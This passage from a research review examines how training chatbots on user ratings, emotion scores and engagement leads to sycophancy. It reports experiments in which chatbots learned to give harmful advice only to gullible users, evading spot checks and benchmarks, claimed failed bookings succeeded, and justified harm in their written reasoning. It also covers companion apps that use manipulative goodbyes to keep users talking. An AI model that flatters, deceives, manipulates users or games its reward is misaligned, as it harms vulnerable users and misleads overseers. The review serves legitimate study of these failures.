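In these first experiments every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy, because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers therefore mixed "gameable" therapy users, who gave high ratings to harmful support, with users who didn't. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

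Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating almost everyone else properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group shrank. Such a chatbot is hard to catch with spot checks. If an auditor read 50 random conversations, there would be a 36% chance that none involved a gameable user.

In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot still learned to target the gameable users, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful at first.

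In another test, both kinds of user began with identical messages and no notes, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Because it could not reliably tell which kind of user it was talking to, it also behaved harmfully toward some people who gave it no reward.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning. One test user had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of falling asleep at work. When he was described in the notes as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a small dose. When he was described as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it suggested other ways to cope. In its written reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers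 call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). Their prompt pressed the chatbot very hard to explain its motives, and written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer. But someone who checked the reasoning only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of the harmful advice.

### Safety tests and attempted fixes

Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. The tests contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

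The team first tried mixing ordinary safety-training examples into each round. This did little to reduce harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

The team also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that turned rejected conversations into examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. The filter's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions classed hiding errors as deceptive, but it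 still accepted many of these conversations.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. This may be because users rated the more indulgent replies in those conversations higher, so training still reinforced indulgence. If so, a company can't make this kind of training safe just by deleting the worst examples.

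### Adding people who want validation

The therapy chatbot usually had notes that revealed what kind of user it was talking to, but in most training on emotional reactions the chatbot has none. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests what happens without such notes. It uses the method from *RLVER*, which rewards a chatbot for raising a simulated user's emotion score. Of RLVER's 500 user profiles, 24.6% describe someone who privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong.

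The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model that Tencent had used, with these validation-seeking users making up 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of all users. They trained it three times at each share except 12%, where they trained it once. They then gave each version 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be at fault in 500 of the posts and blameless in the other 500.

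A reply counted as approval if it told the author that they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. The language models Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 labelled the replies. Two people also labelled 150 of them, and where both people gave the same label, the models matched it at least 96% of the time.

Before training, the chatbot approved of 34% of authors who were at fault. When it was trained without validation-seekers, the figure stayed between 34% and 36%. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, the figure rose by 3.1 points when measured with Qwen3.6 and 4.4 points when measured with Gemma-4.

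Some versions of the posts ended with a request to be told directly if the author was in the wrong, but this hardly helped. Across the six model versions trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, approval of authors at fault rose by 11 points when they asked for honesty and by 13 points when they didn't. The researchers estimate that asking for honesty blocked 13% of the increase, with a plausible range from −18% to 34%. The data are therefore consistent with either no protection or a modest amount.

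Several checks support the conclusion that the mix of users caused the change:

- Versions trained without validation-seekers never moved more than 3 points from the original, however far training had changed the model in other ways.
- The effect remained when the researchers replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation that ignored the user's private goal. It shrank from 17 to 13 points for posts asking for honesty. The rating model could still see how the user reacted, so it may have picked up the same preference indirectly.
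- New wordings of the requests gave similar results. A third, more lenient judge model found a smaller rise of 1.1 points for every 10 points of validation-seekers.

A version of Llama trained with 50% validation-seekers also approved of more authors who were at fault. When those authors asked for honesty, its approval rate rose by about 18 to 22 points. But the rate also rose by 6 points for one Llama version trained with no validation-seekers, so the mix doesn't explain all of that increase.

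### Discrimination and criterion

A chatbot may approve of more people at fault because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it can tell as well as before but approves more readily. Zhang and colleagues separate these possibilities with signal-detection theory. They assume that each post has a score for how blameless its author seems, and that the chatbot approves whenever the score is above a threshold. They also assume that the scores of blameless authors and authors at fault form two bell curves with the same spread.

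*Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. A lower criterion means readier approval. If H is the share of blameless authors who get approval and F is the share of authors at fault who do, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The original chatbot approved of 61% of blameless authors and 34% of those at fault. Since z(0.61) is 0.28 and z(0.34) is −0.41, d′ is 0.69 and c is 0.07. The other two rows of this table are invented for comparison.

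| Chatbot | Approves of blameless | Approves of those at fault | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower bar | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Worse discrimination | 61% | 47% | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The real results resemble the second row. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered the criterion by 0.46 or 0.69, depending on the judge model. Discrimination didn't fall, and may have risen slightly (by 0.12 or 0.06).

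Overall accuracy alone may not reveal a chatbot's lower bar for approval. With 500 authors at fault and 500 blameless ones, the chatbot in the second row approves of 65 more authors at fault than the original does, and 60 more blameless ones. If withholding approval counts as the correct verdict for an author at fault, the number of correct verdicts falls only from 635 to 630.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fix should make the chatbot less ready to approve, rather than teach it to recognise fault. That follows from their results, but the chatbot was poor at recognising fault to begin with. A d′ of 0.69 means that it would rate a random blameless author as more blameless than a random author at fault only about 69% of the time. The forum's verdicts are also the opinions of strangers who heard one side of the story, so some of the chatbot's apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

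### Missed benchmarks, released models and unreliable penalties

Common benchmarks didn't show that the trained models were more likely to approve of authors at fault. On a standard set of sycophancy tests, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original, while their approval of such authors rose by 6 to 25 points. Scores on EQ-Bench3 showed no relation to the share of validation-seekers. A third benchmark measures emotional validation, but it usually counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also tells the author what they did wrong.

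The researchers then compared empathetic chatbots that other teams had released with the models they were built from. Five of the six usable chatbots were more likely than their original models to approve of authors who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Kardia-R1 had the largest increase, from 30% to 64%. These chatbots differ from their original models in data, reward and training method, so the comparison can't show that validation-seeking users caused the change.

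Before running this comparison, Zhang and colleagues predicted that two chatbots would show the effect. A Tencent chatbot did, by 3 to 6 points. The prediction failed for the other, MINT-4B, which showed a fall of 0.4 points according to one judge model and a rise of 2.6 according to the other.

Their attempts to repair the training were also unreliable. They tried penalising approval of users whose private goal was to reflect on the problem. Approval fell in one run and rose in another. In a third, it fell in conversations like those used in training but rose for forum posts that asked for honesty. They also tried a penalty based on whether the user was at fault. The first version failed. The second removed all the unwanted approval in one run, part of it in another and none in a third. The team didn't test the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, so these failures aren't evidence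 against it.

### When a model can tell who wants what

Williams and colleagues found that training taught a chatbot to single people out, while Zhang and colleagues found that it made a chatbot more lenient with everyone. The results differ mostly because of what each chatbot could learn about its users. In Zhang and colleagues' training, a user's opening message revealed little about their private goal. A classifier that predicted the goal from this message scored 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Theories of hidden context predict that a system with so little information about individual users will serve an average of them.

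In the earlier example of reassurance and candour, reassurance gains 1 point from a user who wants it and loses 0.1 from anyone else. It therefore scores higher on average than candour when the chance that the user wants it is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, which is why reassuring everyone scored highest when 25% wanted it. If only 2% want it and the chatbot can't tell which ones, candour scores highest. But if the chatbot can recognise that 2%, it scores highest by reassuring them and staying candid with the rest. In real training the change is more gradual, because the gains and losses vary between conversations.

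Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by stating each user's goal during training. The chatbot then approved of validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It approved of other users at fault less often than the original model did, by 5 to 33 percentage points depending on the run and the judge. Overall, its approval still didn't depend on fault any more than before.

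The two studies had different results with meaningless cues. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, the model targeted users based on a favourite colour, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an arbitrary tag didn't lead to targeting. The second result is weak evidence that cues need to be meaningful, because it comes from a single run in which the model had settled into a different way of earning reward.

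If these results carry over to products, letting a chatbot remember past conversations could protect users who want candour while making its flattery of others more extreme, because it would know more about each user. A lower bar for approval and targeted flattery also need different tests. A tester can detect the lower bar by comparing the model's approval of people who are at fault with its approval of people who aren't. Detecting targeting requires a test that includes the cues that identify users who reward flattery.

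### The dispute over warmth

A reward based on people's feelings tends to make a chatbot warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, argue that a warmer style can itself make a model less accurate. They took 1,617 real chatbot conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies more warmly without changing their content, and trained five models to imitate the new replies. The training used no ratings or reactions, so the experiment tests the effect of warmth separately from the incentive to please.

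On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, which is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

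The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the original models or better, which suggests that the training process alone didn't cause the errors. Shorter answers explained little of the gap. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

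In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison lacks a neutral control. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, using the original replies, warm rewrites, or replies whose tone depended on the topic. The original replies often did as much damage as the warm ones. One version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 27 points on a mathematics test after training on the original replies and 23 after training on the warm ones. The researchers blame the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions.

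They then made a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Warm training on this set left most scores nearly unchanged. It did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. These are the shares of honest responses:

| Model | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone chosen by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
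| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Shi and colleagues show that training on ordinary conversation data can damage a model even without added warmth, and that warm training doesn't have to reduce accuracy on most tasks. But for all three models, the version trained to be warm everywhere scored lower for honesty on MASK than the version whose tone depended on the topic. Tone may not be the only reason, because the topic-based version was trained to be firm on questions that invite sycophancy, which may have taught it to disagree as well as to sound firm. MASK also has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

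The two teams' controls gave conflicting results. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold training did little harm, while Shi and colleagues' neutral training did a lot. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and mostly different models, and a concise style may suit factual questions better than a neutral one does. Unsuitable data also doesn't explain why the warm models' extra errors became more common when users were sad. Warmth and unsuitable data probably both cause harm, and a builder can probably avoid much of it by using warmth where it fits. Replies can be both warm and candid. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, 52 of the 150 replies were warm and named the author's fault.

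Commercial models also differ in how they respond to distress. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) gave six of them the same facts from a user who sounded either neutral or distressed, and scored how strongly they supported the user's premature decision. The average score was 27.9 for neutral users and 41.8 for distressed ones. Two Google models' scores rose by 13 and 25 points, while Claude Opus's showed no significant change. So a model's support can stay steady when a user is upset, although the comparison can't show which part of its training made the difference.

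### Testing RLVER with difficult users

The simulated users in these experiments were mostly cooperative. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Break RLVER?*, tested Tencent's chatbots with users who gaslight, escalate and press for unconditional validation. They ran 480 conversations with trained and untrained models and designed the scoring to penalise stock phrases.

The version trained with PPO and written thoughts had an average final emotion score of 0.963 out of 1, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often. Training made it better at improving the user's mood, but a separate measure of how well it tracked the user's emotional state showed no significant improvement (p = 0.65). S K and colleagues limit this conclusion to their own kind of simulator and say it isn't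 evidence that the chatbot is ready for clinical use.

The audit is good evidence that this training didn't make the chatbot's behaviour break down under pressure. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, since someone who demands validation may end the conversation happy because they got it. The audit didn't measure approval of people at fault, so its results are compatible with the lower threshold for approval that Zhang and colleagues found.

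### What simulated users leave unproved

None of the training in these experiments used reactions from real people. Williams and colleagues designed their advice setting so that simulated users who took a risk enjoyed it, and in their booking setting the tool always failed. They acknowledge this but argue that the results still matter if even a few real people give high ratings to harmful replies. People might do so because they like validation, judge too soon, can't see what the chatbot did or want to cause trouble. The researchers didn't run the experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

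The argument about a small minority of users also depends on how much feedback they give. Every simulated conversation received a rating, whereas users of Meta's chatbot left a heart on about one message in a thousand. At that rate, a group that sent 2% of the messages would leave only about 20 hearts if the total were a million messages, but about 20,000 if it were a billion. Scarce feedback therefore protects users of a small product more than users of a large one.

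Nobody knows how many real users want validation, or how strongly the others dislike it. The rise of 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers depends on both, so it can't be applied directly to a product. Simulated users may also be too easy to help. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) notes that they often explain themselves clearly and accept support within a few turns, which makes chatbots look better than they are.

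In Williams and colleagues' experiments, each conversation ended after one or two replies from the chatbot, so no user came back to complain that it had lied about making a booking. Real users would complain, and a company that trained its chatbot on those complaints might teach it to stop lying about bookings. Complaints would do less to correct flattery, because a user who hears that a quarrel was entirely her sister's fault may never find out what the chatbot left out.

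## Failures in released products

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and many users complained that the new version flattered them absurdly. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Released products are harder to learn from than experiments, because companies seldom publish what they train their systems to maximise. A company can also use a metric without training on it, for example to choose between finished versions of a model. So evidence that a company tracked a metric, or made money when it rose, doesn't show that a system learned to raise it.

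### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted within days of the release, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

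Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of the in-house experts who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

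*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports employees' recollections that OpenAI tested a handful of versions on users and that the winner was one staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure, but doesn't mention return visits or how much they counted.

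According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

Thumbs ratings were therefore part of the reward, and return visits helped decide which version to release. The company's accounts and the Times investigation do not show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to bring people back. But choosing the version with the most return visits still mildly optimises for them, because it favours whatever made people return, including flattery.

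OpenAI itself linked the flattery to the thumbs reward, in what it called an early assessment. Going back to an older version removed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which one caused the flattery, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs reward. The diagnosis is plausible, since simulated ratings produced similar behaviour in the laboratory. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

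After users complained, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which removed the flattery that people found ridiculous but left a milder kind in place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version, which OpenAI kept because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

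The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a serious reason to study the product, but they can't be attributed to the thumbs reward, because the April update was available for only a few days and nothing in the reporting links individual cases to a particular part of the training.

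OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found the new model better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, February 2026) reported that people were trying to recreate the old model. Their loyalty shows that GPT-4o mattered to them. It doesn't show whether they would endorse how it treated them, though it would be wrong to assume they wouldn't.

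Return visits remained a goal for OpenAI, even though the version it withdrew had scored better on that measure in April 2025. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to something useful. This is a fair argument, and a decision to come back is usually better evidence of value than a long session.

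### Facebook's points for emotional reactions

Facebook's news feed ranks posts by a score based partly on the reactions each post is likely to get. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal documents to reconstruct how the company weighted the emoji reactions it had added beside the "like" button.

| Date | One "angry" reaction | One "love" or "sad" reaction |
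|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes |

In 2017, people were posting less and talking to each other less on Facebook, and the company wanted to reverse this. It gave emoji reactions more weight than likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort, so the post had probably made a stronger impression. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects that the Washington Post's headline made it look as if Facebook had singled out anger, when all five new reactions had the same weight. Facebook was rewarding strong feeling of any kind, which is closer to rewarding arousal than anger.

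A system that gives every feeling the same weight can't distinguish content people want more of from content they want less of. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show that they disliked something. When people followed this advice to ask for less of some content, Facebook's formula still counted their clicks in favor of showing it.

Staff worried early on that the weights would favour spam and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Some employees proposed lowering the weight of angry reactions, but managers stopped a worldwide change at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that the company had been cautious because it chose not to treat one emotion differently from another. One employee defended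 anger as a "core human emotion", and another argued that angry posts might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

Angry reactions were a small part of the total. A document from 2020 puts them at 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, they would have been worth about 2.1 billion likes, roughly a thirtieth of the actual number. The weight could still have moved posts that drew a lot of anger closer to the top of people's feeds.

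The scores also had no upper limit, and their distribution had the kind of heavy tail that worries theorists. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but this made no practical difference to a post with a billion points.

After Facebook set the weight of anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site didn't change. This is the best evidence in the documents that the weight had done damage and that removing it did the company little harm. It isn't conclusive, because Facebook made other changes at about the same time, such as raising the weights of "love" and "sad" and no longer counting single-character comments. The Post's report also doesn't give the size of the effects.

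The findings concern what people saw and don't show that the weights made users angrier. The emoji also can't explain every change in the feed. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that Facebook's shift towards "meaningful interactions" had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns. That shift also gave much more weight to comments, with a reply worth up to 30 likes. Facebook said it wanted to favour posts that start conversations between family and friends. Arguments also produce comments, so the measure could rise without improving anyone's experience.

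### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. In 2018 it had 660 million users in five countries. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team judged success by the average number of turns in a conversation and treated a higher number as better engagement. The average rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in 2016 and stayed there. In the team's own study, conversations between people averaged 9.

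The XiaoIce paper describes chatting as a decision process in which conversation turns are the reward. But engineers wrote many of XiaoIce's abilities by hand, and the team describes its work as trial and error. People did much of the optimising by building new features and keeping the ones that worked, so XiaoIce was not a single program that learned to prolong conversations.

Zhou and colleagues anticipated that a chatbot could lengthen a conversation by repeatedly replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but that people would tire of it. They therefore averaged conversation length over one to six months and also counted active users. They added practical functions, such as controlling household devices, which make conversations shorter but which they expected to build trust. Their measure is much better than the length of one session, but it still gives the same score to a conversation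 that helps someone through a bad week and one that replaces seeing friends.

XiaoIce also responded to inferred emotion. One of its most popular features was a 33-day comfort programme that started when the software detected very negative feeling in a user's messages. The team reports that it had run in more than 50 million sessions as a sign of its popularity, but that figure doesn't show how many people felt better.

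The longest text conversation with XiaoIce lasted more than 29 hours and ran to 7,151 turns. To protect users' health, the team limited sessions to 30 minutes, which forced short breaks. XiaoIce could also suggest going to bed if a user started a long activity at two in the morning. Both measures worked against the metric the team was trying to raise. Zhou and colleagues write that users might become addicted to a companion with a "perfect" personality, and ask whether a user should stay in control if she is cutting herself off from everyone else.

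One conversation that the XiaoIce team presents as a success shows how hard such cases are to judge. A woman waiting for a late train says good night, and XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. It soon suggests that they both go to bed, but she keeps talking. When she says good night again, it remarks that it's almost morning, and a little later it asks whether she sometimes feels lonely. They talk for more than 30 turns, partly about love and a former boyfriend. The team believes the conversation helped her recover her confidence after a break-up. That may be right, and nothing in the transcript shows that the turn-count measure caused XiaoIce's replies. But a conversation this long would score highly on that measure whether it helped her or only kept her awake.

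### Chai's reward for staying

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its published work has the clearest link between a reward and users' behaviour, because the company compared randomly chosen groups of real users. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the method:

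1. Take millions of past replies and record whether the user carried on talking and whether they pressed a button to ask for a different reply.
2. Train a small reward model to predict these reactions.
3. Have the chatbot draft four replies to each new message.
4. Send the one with the highest predicted score.

The reward model was used only to choose between the chatbot's drafts, not to change the chatbot itself, so this was a fairly weak form of optimisation. The researchers tested three versions of the reward model for 30 days, each with its own group of new users, and compared them with a chatbot that had no reward model.

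| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative increases. If 10% of users would normally be active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that share to about 13%. In other tests, conversation length rose by up to 70%.

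The reward model that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. A request for a different reply is a small complaint, and avoiding such complaints seems to have kept more users than prolonging the chat did. This agrees with the theoretical argument that session length is a poor guide to what people value. It also shows that a company can easily discover this by measuring an outcome it didn't train on, such as whether users return.

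Star ratings worked less well. Users gave 84% of rated replies the top score of four stars, so the ratings did little to identify the best replies. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be chance, while one that predicted whether it would get at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%.

Irvine and colleagues argue that people talk for longer and return more often when they find a chatbot captivating. They didn't measure whether users were happier, lonelier or glad to have stayed. The experiment is strong evidence that the reward increased use, but only indirect evidence that it benefited users and no evidence that it harmed them.

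### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each of six apps, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Examples of manipulation include saying that the user is leaving too soon, hinting at a secret, claiming to need the user, and describing the chatbot grabbing the user's arm.

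| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The reported average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers had expected to behave differently. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. Both figures are for conversations in which a simulated user says goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, people said goodbye in only 12% to 23%, though more often in long ones.

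De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
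|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint made people more curious but didn't raise their expected enjoyment of continuing, so enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. Other tactics made people angry enough to reply. Among those who wrote again, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. An engagement metric would count all of these messages as successes.

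The experiment has two weaknesses. The neutral reply closed the conversation while most of the others invited an answer, so an ordinary friendly question might also have kept people talking. Participants also said goodbye when instructed to, and people with their own reason to leave may be harder to delay.

The hint worked best, and people who read it were no more likely to want to quit than those who read the neutral reply. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove the hint. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the research, notes that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate. But De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this particular tactic.

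These results don't show what the apps were trained on. Most of the apps earn more when people stay longer, which gives their companies a motive to reward engagement, but the manipulative replies could have other causes. A language model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce clingy replies without being rewarded for them, and on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have had possessive personalities. Chai, the only one of these companies whose training on engagement is described above, had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five commercial apps. Its system may have changed between 2023 and the audit, but the result counts against assuming that a reward for engagement must produce such goodbyes. The audit found none from Flourish, but Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, ownership and business model, so the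 comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

Companies also build some attention-holding features directly into their apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the screens of five popular companion apps and found game-like features and many *dark patterns*, designs that steer users against their own interests.

Less dramatic habits can also prolong a conversation. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults with AI partners, participants described companions that ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion that he felt down, and said that its reply had made him feel better. The companion then asked him to describe the feeling further and offered to keep talking for as long as he liked. He may have welcomed the follow-up, and the study can't show whether a reward produced it.

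AI companions can also reduce loneliness, apparently because people feel heard, as De Freitas and colleagues found before they studied farewells. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is a good reason not to call companions addictive by nature, though three weeks of assigned use may differ from months with a companion that someone has chosen.

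## Comparing what users like with what they endorse

A company that trains its system on heart reactions, or picks the version that brings people back, can see those numbers rise even if the system has drifted away from what users want. To detect that drift, the company needs evidence it didn't use to train the system or choose the version. The best evidence comes from users who know what the system did and have had time to think.

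That evidence can show that users *reject* the system, meaning they would rather have had something else once they know how it works and what came of using it. It can instead show a *downside*, such as poorer judgement or an unrepaired friendship. People often knowingly accept downsides, so finding one is a reason to ask users about it, but doesn't show what they will say.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' wishes

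*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. Twitter's ranking predicted what each user would engage with, for example by replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, a browser extension installed by 806 users in the United States collected the top ten tweets Twitter had chosen for each user, before the user could see them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, shuffled together.

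This table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, participants in the audit slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked, so the audit doesn't show that users would reject the ranking. But they wanted the political tweets it picked slightly less than the newest political tweets, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Participants judged individual tweets rather than the ranking as a whole.

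The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter tests its rankings on how well they bring people back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions. If the researchers had chosen their outcomes after seeing the results, they could have reported the extra happiness and left out the anger.

They also built a third list for each person, using the ten tweets from the same set that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's top-ranked ones. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. People's stated wishes can therefore be biased too, though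 this part of the study was exploratory and each list drew on only about twenty tweets.

The unranked list of newest tweets is also an imperfect comparison. Over the years, Twitter's ranking had influenced which accounts people followed, and therefore which tweets appeared in that list.

### Trusting the reply that takes your side

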